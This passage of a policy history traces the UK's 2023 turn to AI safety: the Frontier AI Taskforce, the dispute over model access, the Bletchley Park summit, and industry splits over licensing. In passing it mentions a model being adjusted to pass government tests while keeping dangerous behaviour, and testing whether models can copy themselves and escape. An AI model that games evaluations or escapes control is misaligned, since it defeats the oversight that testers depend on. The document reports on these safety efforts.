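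The word "frontier" is a better clue that AI safety researchers influenced the government. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors published a paper arguing that governments should regulate frontier AI. The co-authors included Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. Two months later the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had launched a Frontier Model Forum in July, so officials could have picked up the word from the companies. Anderljung also co-wrote the history by Ritchie and colleagues, which traces how the term spread.

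In June 2023, the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test AI safety. Britain already had its Taskforce by then, so the proposal cannot have led to its creation. The former Conservative leader William Hague backed the proposal alongside Blair, which may have made testing look more respectable to both main parties. The institute later became better known for promoting AI in government. Dunn reports its 2024 estimate that AI could save the state £37 billion a year.

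### How the Taskforce turned to safety

The government first announced the Taskforce on 13 March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. This was a day before OpenAI released GPT-4 and more than a week before the date on the pause letter, so neither can have prompted it.

The plan at that stage was mainly economic. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, published on 24 April, said the money would go into infrastructure for large AI models and into buying AI for public services. Ministers expected the first pilots within six months and wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the Taskforce would give priority to safety and reliability, but her reason was that businesses and the public would then trust AI enough to use it.

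Ministers modelled the AI taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The venture capitalist Kate Bingham ran that body in 2020, reporting directly to the prime minister, and bought vaccines much faster than government departments normally make purchases. The AI taskforce was also to have a chair from outside government, with direct access to Sunak and authority to make decisions quickly.

Safety became a higher priority on 18 June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research ahead of the November summit a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth cannot have made this change while leading the Taskforce, because ministers announced it along with his appointment. Clifford was advising on the Taskforce at the time, so he could have pushed for the change, but no published draft shows who did.

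The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, published on 7 September 2023, described the mission as building a team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It did not mention public-service pilots. Hogarth called the Taskforce a start-up inside government, though he had less freedom than the phrase suggests. The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose top official was responsible for the Taskforce's spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary.

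Ministers had set up the Taskforce largely to spread AI, but in about six months it became a body that looked for AI's dangers. The government completed the change at the summit in November, when it turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said that Hogarth and the advisory board would stay, with Hogarth as chair, and that the institute would test models before and after release. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the Taskforce's other two jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities, stayed with the department.

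### The board, the staff and the partners

Hogarth's advisory board initially had seven members. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano supplied expertise in AI. Three members came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. The others were Clifford, as vice-chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. No member was known mainly for work on discrimination or surveillance. The security officials could help with tests that a university would struggle to run, because checking whether a model can explain how to make a weapon may require secret knowledge of the weapon.

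When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety, which suggests that a junior expert already in the department may have mattered as much as some better-known advisers.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from three years to 50 in the first 11 weeks, and Hogarth (2023) put it at 150 in the second progress report, on 30 October. This figure mainly reflects how many people the Taskforce hired and is a poor measure of how good their tests were. Still, the Taskforce had plainly attracted people who could have earned far more in industry.

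Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director while keeping his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge, who had come up with the idea of a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, helped plan the research. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Leung, from OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, joined in October. Sunak also let Ollie Ilott, a senior official in his private office, leave to run the Taskforce's civil service team.

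The September report named six organisations that would work with the Taskforce:

- ARC Evals, the testing arm of the Alignment Research Center
- Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory
- RAND, through a team that included Jeff Alstott
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company
- the Collective Intelligence Project, which would help to develop tests for social effects
- the Center for AI Safety, which would connect the Taskforce with other scientists before the summit

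By the end of October the Taskforce had eleven partner organisations. The second report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific among the additions and announced two more. Apollo Research would study deception and the loss of human control, and OpenMined would build technical tools for research across governments. The Taskforce planned to demonstrate four kinds of risk at the summit: misuse, harm to society, loss of control and unpredictable progress.

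Christiano still led the Alignment Research Center, so one member of the advisory board ran an organisation that was also a Taskforce partner. The choice is easy to defend because few other groups outside the companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. But the government should have explained the conflict of interest, and the September report introduced Christiano and ARC Evals without mentioning their connection.

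### The Downing Street meeting

Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei met Sunak and Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, on 24 May. The fullest account is in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The meeting, in the Cabinet Room, began with a polite discussion of what AI could do for the economy. Sunak then surprised his guests by saying he wanted to talk about the risks.

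According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If the declaration was the extinction statement, TIME's account cannot be quite right, because the Center for AI Safety published that statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The meeting's date is well established, since the UK Government issued a joint statement about it the same day, and STV News quotes Sunak saying on 30 May that he had met the company heads "last week".

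Sunak may have learned privately that the executives had signed or were about to sign, since organisers gather signatures before they publish. Or TIME's sources may have merged the meeting with a later conversation. The sources are unlikely to have been thinking of the pause letter, because none of the three executives had signed it. The joint statement confirms that the meeting covered existential threats, so the mistake, if it is one, does not change what they talked about. But if Sunak won the companies' cooperation on 24 May, the later publication of the statement the executives signed cannot have helped him.

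TIME reports that Sunak also got each executive to agree that his government could examine new models before release. The joint statement doesn't mention this and says only that the companies would work closely with the Taskforce. They may have agreed to it at the meeting and left it out of the statement, or agreed to it over the following weeks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the whole institute to this meeting. That overstates the meeting's role, because the Taskforce was already a month old and funded.

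### What "early or priority access" meant

Sunak made the promise public on 12 June, telling a technology conference in London that the companies would "give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but none of the technical details. "Early" suggests access before a model's public release, while "priority" could mean little more than being served ahead of others.

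TIME describes several possible arrangements. The government might get the weights, which would let it study the inside of a model. It might run the models on its own secure computers, where it could safely ask about nuclear secrets. Or it might get only a link to a model on the company's computers, where staff could watch the tests.

The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. They regarded the weights as their most valuable property and had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if they gave the weights to Britain, other governments, including undemocratic ones, would ask for them too. Relations became strained. Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted by typing questions to a model. They dropped the request and admitted in private that they should never have made it.

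This explanation is convincing for tests of misuse, because a tester can find out whether a model would help someone design a virus mainly by asking it questions. But the Taskforce's September report also promised its researchers computers for interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, and for fine-tuning, which means giving a model further training. By going without the weights, the government gave up some of this work as well as a bargaining position. Its researchers could do interpretability research only on models whose developers had published the weights, and could fine-tune a model only if a company allowed it.

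The next problem was that companies could log the tests. A company that read the government's questions could adjust its model to pass while leaving the dangerous behaviour in place. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type secret information into the models. They would ask about a harmless virus instead of a deadly one, on the assumption that a model able to plan advanced experiments with a harmless virus could also plan them with a deadly one.

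The compromise protected both sides' secrets, but the government had to trust that nobody was keeping logs. The models ran on the companies' computers, so the government had no obvious way to check.

Ministers and officials described the deal more confidently than the negotiations justified. In September the Taskforce announced that the companies had committed to "deep model access", a stronger phrase than Sunak had used. At the end of October, more than four months after the prime minister announced the access, the Taskforce was still working with the companies "to secure" it. But by the time the AI Safety Institute published its third progress report, almost eight months after the Taskforce's work began, it had started testing advanced models before release.

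The dispute over weights shows that allies like Clifford and Hogarth could win small concessions by staying on good terms with the companies, such as early use of a chat interface, but not the weights, which the companies valued most. Sunak had some leverage, because a company that publicly broke its word to a prime minister shortly before his summit would have looked bad. But he had no law that could force a company to cooperate, and most of the companies were beyond Britain's reach anyway. TIME reports that officials chose to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing access altogether.

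This dependence continued after the negotiations. The institute often did not publish its results, citing security and the companies' intellectual property, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had fixed the problems testers found. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system. Ritchie and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the institute for moving as fast as a technology start-up. Clark was well placed to judge its speed, but a testing body should not rely too much on praise from the companies it tests.

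### Effective altruism and private interests

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that people linked to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's AI plans. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* cited Politico's reporting as evidence that organisations connected to the movement were gaining influence in both the United States and Britain. A month later *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, argued that the Taskforce included adherents of effective altruism and might put private interests before public safety.

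Effective altruists were an important source of staff and ideas for the Taskforce, but its list of partners does not support the stronger claim that they controlled it. Of the eleven partners, ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research worked mainly on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy had funded Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and RAND. But at least half of the partners were security firms, AI companies or groups with other interests, and three of the seven board members were national security officials. De Zoete came from Conservative politics and Clifford from start-up investing.

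The charge about private interests is stronger against Clifford than against Hogarth. Before starting work, Hogarth agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. These measures were stricter than any known to have applied to Jason Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust. Clifford, one of Sunak's main links to the AI companies, took a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First to prepare the summit. However, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) points out that Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022.

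The government had said in the September progress report that its normal conflict-of-interest rules would apply to everyone the Taskforce appointed. This was a sensible safeguard against personal gain, but it did not address Clarke's question of whether ministers were hearing too much from people who shared one view of AI.

Later events made critics more suspicious. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that in September 2025 the committee, which vets former ministers' jobs, considered Sunak's application to become a paid adviser to Anthropic. A year later Clifford joined the company to lead its work with governments outside North America, while remaining chair of ARIA. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quotes an MP who called this a "clear conflict of interest". Figueiredo's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause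 any conflict* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that he would take no part in ARIA's decisions affecting the company. None of this is evidence that either man favoured Anthropic in 2023. In that year's main dispute, over the weights, the government began by asking for something Anthropic strongly opposed.

### Posts and budgets compared with advice and drafts

Influence is easier to prove in London than in Washington, because Hogarth's is visible in whom he hired and which organisations he chose as partners, while the proof of RAND's influence on Biden's executive order is in unpublished drafts. One of Hogarth's partners was Alstott's team at RAND, so Alstott was advising the British government in the same month he testified to the US Senate.

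Someone with an official post can also keep adjusting a policy after it begins. Hogarth could change the plan after a setback, as the government did when it settled for testing through a chat interface. Alstott could not do this once the order had left out his boldest proposal. However, the order's reporting duties had legal force, which the British promise lacked, and they applied whether or not a company was on good terms with the White House.

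Advocates in government posts also needed support from people outside government. Hogarth wrote in October that AI researchers in the San Francisco area had been urging colleagues to join the Taskforce and using "their goodwill with company leaders" to promote its work. These researchers could help with recruitment and access, the areas where the Taskforce was weakest.

Taking office seems to have narrowed what Hogarth asked for in public. In April 2023 he wanted companies to slow down, but neither of his progress reports that year repeated the demand. Both concentrated on hiring, testing and computing power. He may have changed his mind, or decided that a government able to test models had to come first, but he also now needed the companies' cooperation every week. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank without that constraint, warned of "considerable risks to moving too slowly"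 when the government decided in February 2024 that it could still wait before passing binding rules.

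## The openness of Downing Street and the Bletchley Park summit

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government planned to leave AI mostly to existing regulators. By June he was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety. He could change course quickly because a British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons needs little permission. He used this freedom to build a testing body and bring other governments to Bletchley Park, but chose not to pass a law.

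### From the white paper to June

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to take account of them, but said they would drop the idea if the voluntary approach worked.

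Ministers did want a central unit to watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, such as biosecurity risks and existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. But they thought it "premature" to write specific rules for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

They also suggested that the government could monitor the computing power that companies use to train large models, perhaps through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". AI safety advocates would have liked this idea. Biden imposed a similar reporting duty by executive order seven months later. Sunak never put one to Parliament, though his party controlled it.

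In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the white paper's recognition that general-purpose models might need different rules from other AI. It also pointed out that a lot had happened since March.

Britain announced the summit on 7 June. Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted the country to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He described the Taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety and said no other government was spending as much. He had already changed his mind about what the money was for when ministers announced the Taskforce's shift to safety six days later.

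Some people expected Sunak's move towards safety to lead to laws, but the regulation never came. Stephenson Harwood's *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) described the speech as part of a move away from putting innovation first and towards greater regulation. The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation* reported that he was presenting Britain as a possible home for a global regulator.

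### Sunak's motives

Sunak spoke most openly about investment. Growing the economy was one of his five priorities as prime minister, and he told the June audience that he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world for technology businesses. On 26 October he told the Royal Society, in a speech published by the UK Government, that leading on safe AI would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment". But the wish for investment could also support light regulation. In March, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had argued that light regulation would encourage foreign AI companies to come to Britain.

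Sunak also wanted a role for Britain after Brexit. Donelan had written in the white paper that Brexit left the country free to choose its own approach to AI. When Sunak went to Washington in June, someone asked him whether Britain was too small to be the centre of AI regulation, according to NCC Group's *News reaction* (2023). TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame* reports that he saw an advantage in being a "mid-sized country" that others could trust. The weakness in this plan was that Britain had given up its say in the rules of the EU's much larger market.

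The case that Sunak was motivated by his legacy rests mostly on timing. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a think tank, suggested that Sunak had perhaps less than a year left in office and might have seen AI as his best chance to leave a mark. AI might also have been a welcome distraction from problems at home. After the summit, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill (2023) mentioned speculation that Sunak might want a job in Silicon Valley if he lost the election. This is plausible, but none of it is direct evidence of what Sunak was thinking.

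There is better evidence that Sunak believed what he was saying. He raised the risks himself at the private meeting with AI executives on 24 May, where he had no audience to impress. He had been interested in AI before ChatGPT and doubled the number of AI scholarships as chancellor, though that shows enthusiasm for the technology rather than fear of it. Gill also thought Sunak was sincere, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes.

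His belief in the danger had limits. In the October speech, he said that the one "in my heart" would have been about AI's opportunities. He called losing control of AI an unlikely and extreme case, said that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He seems to have decided that a small chance of disaster was worth investigating, which is roughly what AI safety advocates had been arguing for years.

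Brexit, the search for investment and the approaching election were already factors in March, when ministers thought rules for language models were premature. Those factors cannot by themselves explain why the policy had changed by June. By then, company heads and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had warned the government about the technology, and GPT-4 had shown how fast it was improving. Sunak's sincere concern about AI therefore probably explains the timing best. The other factors help explain why he acted on it through a summit and a testing body, which gave Britain a role abroad and cost businesses very little.

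### What a majority made possible

Sunak had created the science and technology department in February 2023 by rearranging existing ministries, whereas an American president would need Congress to create a new department. The Taskforce was only a unit within Sunak's department, so ministers could set it up, change its purpose and rename it without passing a law.

Money was also easier to find than in Washington. Parliament has to approve government spending, but a prime minister with a majority can normally count on its support. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years and that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. That promise would have reassured researchers thinking of leaving industry for the new institute, though a later government could break it.

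Calling a summit took even less formal power, since Sunak only had to invite people and persuade them to come. He held the summit less than five months after announcing it. One of his two representatives for the event, Matt Clifford, had been in the department for only ten weeks when he gave evidence to MPs on 8 November. The other, Jonathan Black, was on leave from the civil service.

Sunak could have legislated as well. In the white paper, ministers had praised Parliament for its "reliable ability to introduce targeted measures" when new evidence appeared. But in October he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because he believed in encouraging innovation on principle and thought nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. After the summit he accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be needed, but said it was better for now to move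 quickly without them, according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

Sunak's argument about understanding is a good one against detailed rules on how to build a model, but it is much weaker against the reporting duty that ministers had floated in March, because the government could have used the reports to learn about the technology. A short bill would have taken longer than a voluntary agreement, but Sunak did not face the deadlock that had pushed Biden towards executive action.

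The King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's bills for the coming year, did not include one on AI, although the Commons science committee had recommended a narrow bill. The committee questioned Mian and Clifford the next day. Mian said the government had not seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

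Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian did not know. Clark said it would be "the most bizarre remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed any change, and warned that the next opportunity to legislate might not come until 2025. Clifford replied that AI mostly makes familiar harms more common, so regulators need skills and staff more than new powers. He made an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, which he thought the AI Safety Institute could deal with. Clark accepted that regulators might already have the powers they needed but said it was worth checking. Clark had the stronger argument, since Mian had just been unable to say whether the Electoral Commission's powers were sufficient.

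Biden and Sunak were open to outsiders' proposals in different ways. Biden stretched his limited powers to impose reporting duties on companies. Sunak had far more power to make law, but would use it only for proposals that placed no new duties on companies.

### The guest list and the invitation to China

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Sunak chose Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, for its place in the history of computing.

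Clifford told the committee that the organisers had concentrated on frontier models because they wanted governments to talk before the next models arrived. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times as much investment, and neither governments nor the companies could predict what those models would be able to do.

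Clifford divided safety into two questions: (1) what powerful systems can do and who should have access to them, and (2) how far a system's actions match what its user intends. These correspond closely to AI safety advocates' two main fears, misuse and loss of control. He also counted bias and election interference as safety risks, but acknowledged that governments still disagreed about whether "safety" should cover discrimination and unequal economic effects.

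In June the government spoke of bringing together "like-minded" countries at the summit, as NCC Group reported at the time, but in October Sunak confirmed that he had invited China. He argued that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Some of his critics opposed the invitation, and others thought China would never agree to anything.

China took part fully on the first day but attended only one of the two sets of meetings on the second. Donelan chaired that set, which was for ministers from every country. Sunak chaired the other, where a smaller group of governments met the AI companies to discuss testing.

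Clifford insisted that this had always been the plan and did not reflect a disagreement. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, he said, and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so a joint testing scheme would have little point. He also said that the smaller group had "aligned values" and a history of working together on security. The second reason was probably at least as important, since governments would be discussing tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

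### Eight roundtables

The first day's discussions took place around eight tables. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists their subjects and chairs:

- misuse of frontier AI: François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister
- unpredictable advances: Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- loss of control: Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister
- effects on society: Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center
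- what developers should do: Michelle Donelan
- what national governments should do: Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit
- what the international community should do: Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank
- what scientists should do: Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser

Three of the four roundtables on risk therefore dealt with the subjects that most worried AI safety advocates. The fourth covered crime, elections and inequality in a single session. Its participants concluded that AI's effects on society were "an existential threat to democracy". They were applying the safety advocates' most dramatic word, "existential", to the problems that AI ethics advocates cared about.

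Participants at the misuse table concluded that models like GPT-4 made it only "slightly easier" for unskilled people to carry out attacks, but that the danger would grow. Those at the table on loss of control agreed that current models did not pose an existential risk, but thought there was too little evidence to rule one out from future models. They said it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some development.

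In April the government had played down the open letter calling for a pause. Now it was publishing a summary in which a minister from Singapore and her guests treated a partial pause as a serious option. The government said, however, that it was publishing the summaries as the summit's host and that they were not British policy.

The participants at Donelan's own table agreed on the conclusion most awkward for her, that companies' safety policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Six days later her government announced a programme of bills that did not include one on AI.

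Across the two days, participants also raised several bolder proposals. Some wanted to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. Others suggested that in some circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or should begin testing models early in training. These ideas resembled the licensing scheme that Jeff Alstott of RAND had described to American senators in September. Participants agreed only to discuss them again at later summits.

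### What governments and companies agreed

The summit's best-known result was the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, agreed to it, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK's separate statement on the scientific report also lists Mexico, which is not on the declaration's list, and this can cause confusion about the number of countries.

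The governments declared that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of substantial risk. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, had been a specialist concern a few years earlier, but the United States and China both signed a declaration that mentioned it.

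Other parts of the declaration addressed harms in housing, employment and justice, and the need to protect privacy and reduce bias. The countries said they would identify shared risks, build up scientific evidence and develop policies suited to their own circumstances. None took on a legal duty. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls it "a statement of intent".

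Far fewer governments agreed to the statement on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries, which were the members of the G7 group of large democracies plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The other 18 countries behind the declaration, including China, were not part of it. The statement also lists ten company names, but Google and Google DeepMind appear separately, so Clifford counted nine companies. These were the seven that had made commitments at the White House in July, plus the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

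Sunak described this as a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The statement's wording was more cautious. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and to share results where safe. The statement set no deadline and gave no government the power to delay a release.

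Clifford told the committee that anyone who read the statement would see that the companies had agreed to provide access for testing. The statement contains no such promise. The closest wording is in the Chair's Summary, where the companies agree to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. He was more accurate a moment later, when he admitted that a company could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

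Even so, the agreement went further than Sunak's announcement in June, which covered three companies and one government. More companies had now publicly accepted that governments should have a role in testing. A company that refused would have to explain itself to the governments of several of its largest markets, although it would not be breaking any law.

All the countries present also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Bengio was an established ally of the AI safety advocates, but his freedom as chair was limited. According to the UK Government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), he was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, and the participating countries would appoint representatives to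 an advisory panel.

Bengio had only about six months to produce the report, because the organisers wanted it before the next summit. One MP worried that it would be out of date by the time so many countries had agreed on it. Clifford thought the timing was fortunate, since he expected the next generation of models to appear soon afterwards. For AI safety advocates, the report's main value was that it gave officials a regular reason to look at the evidence on catastrophic risk, instead of considering the subject only when a famous scientist signed a letter.

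### The unions and campaigners outside

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, organised the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, two groups that campaign on data and digital rights. The signatories complained in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) that the organisers had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI.

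Their letter, which UNI Global Union quotes, called the summit a "closed-door event" that focused too much on remote existential risks. It pointed out that the companies building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules for them. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already helping to decide who got hired and fired, but working people had not been given "a seat at the table".

Mian answered that reports of a split between present and future risks were "massively oversold". The government had published a list of the civil society groups that attended, and he said they did not all belong to one camp. ADS Group's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* names the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, among the participants. Clifford added that the organisers had not ignored bias. The Taskforce had shown participants a model that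 gave less ambitious advice when a user seemed to be working class.

This was a fair reply to the charge that the summit dealt only with extinction, but a poor one to the unions, who objected to who took part as well as what they discussed. A demonstration of class bias is useful, but it does not give workers a say in what to do about it. When an MP asked about outside groups, Mian mentioned discussions with the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. The first three are research bodies and the fourth represents technology companies.

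The government also had little to show on present harms elsewhere. Clark pointed out that in more than a year, public bodies had published only six reports under a voluntary standard for disclosing the algorithms they use, and that the white paper did not mention the standard. The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's unit for such questions, had also closed. Mian said its members' terms had ended. Clark replied that it was normal to replace members.

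The organisers decided which interests to leave out of the summit. They could not have included everyone who wanted to come in a meeting of 150 people, and a narrower agenda probably made it easier to get so many countries to agree. AI companies had a place in the meeting on testing because they owned the models, while people whose employers or landlords used AI had nothing comparable to bargain with. In 2023, Downing Street was much more open to outsiders with technical expertise or frontier models than to those with complaints about AI already in use.

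### The cost and the verdicts

The summit cost the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology £27.7 million in the 2023/24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is about £185,000 per participant, more than a quarter of the Taskforce's initial budget, and roughly three times the $10 million that Congress let the US AI Safety Institute spend in its first year of funding. The figure excludes any spending by other departments or the police.

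Gill assessed the summit twice for the Institute for Government, first on 26 October, before anyone knew the outcome. In that first piece, Gill thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead on a difficult subject, but called the summit hastily organised and doubted that Sunak had the standing to make it succeed. Kamala Harris had confirmed her attendance only that day. Gill also asked how Britain could lead an international policy on AI when it had not finished working out its own.

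Afterwards Gill judged that the gamble had paid off. Two weeks earlier, Gill said, the agreements on testing, the scientific report and future summits would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". Clifford used almost the same words to MPs, and said that in the summer the organisers would have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. Gill was less impressed by Sunak's public interview with Musk after the summit, in which the prime minister did not challenge large claims about the end of work.

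The two verdicts were based on different standards of success. Before the summit, Gill had said the gamble would pay off if Britain were at the forefront of an international scientific network on AI in three years' time. The later verdict was based on the summit's "narrow" aims, and Gill already suspected that British influence had peaked. Most of the leading companies were American, China had greater economic power, and other countries would host the next summits. Gill advised Britain to try to keep an influential role instead of expecting to dominate.

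## Divisions among companies, experts, parties and governments

Disagreement among powerful people could have helped AI safety advocates in 2023 in two ways. One side in a dispute might have brought the advocates in to strengthen its case. Or the people with a reason to keep the advocates out might have been too divided, or too slow, to organise against them. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the advocates get a hearing while the elite is divided, but the evidence for each would be different. In the first case, officials would have used the advocates against a rival in a dispute that had already begun. In the second, nobody need have used the advocates, and they would have lost ground once their opponents organised, even if the elite remained as divided as before.

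### Companies for and against new rules

Sam Altman asked the Senate to regulate his own industry on 16 May 2023. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows Senator John Kennedy pressing each witness for specific reforms. Altman named three:

1. a new agency that licenses AI projects above a certain level of capability and can take the licence away
2. safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape
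3. audits by independent experts

Altman told another senator that he wanted licensing to apply as companies moved towards artificial general intelligence, not to what existing models could do. The scheme would therefore have posed little threat to OpenAI in the short run.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside Altman, wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. She saw no need for a new agency. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had just got Altman to agree to both an agency and a licence, challenged her. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he says he cannot understand how anyone could think that "the most transformative technology maybe ever" needs no agency.

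The exchange between Graham and Altman was the closest any politician came in public to using one part of the industry against another. But Graham was not fighting a rival in government, and Altman was there as the head of a company. Congress passed no licensing law afterwards.

The companies that talked most about catastrophic risk also disagreed on licensing. In June Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

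The loudest objections came from Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and from technology investors. In October LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", Futurism reported. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The investor Marc Andreessen made the same complaint. In September the investor Bill Gurley said that the leading companies were disparaging open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, because they knew it was their biggest threat (Fortune (2023)).

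These critics had interests of their own. Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, and venture capital firms invest in start-ups that build on free models. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture for this reason, citing Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

The opponents were also late. LeCun signed a letter that Andreessen's firm organised against Biden's executive order, but Biden had already issued it (Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*). In December, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, with members including Intel, Sony and Dell (Fortune (2023)). A co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz met lawmakers and White House officials in Washington the following January, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). In May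 2024, Axios (2024) still described investors and smaller companies as trying to catch up in Congress with the largest firms.

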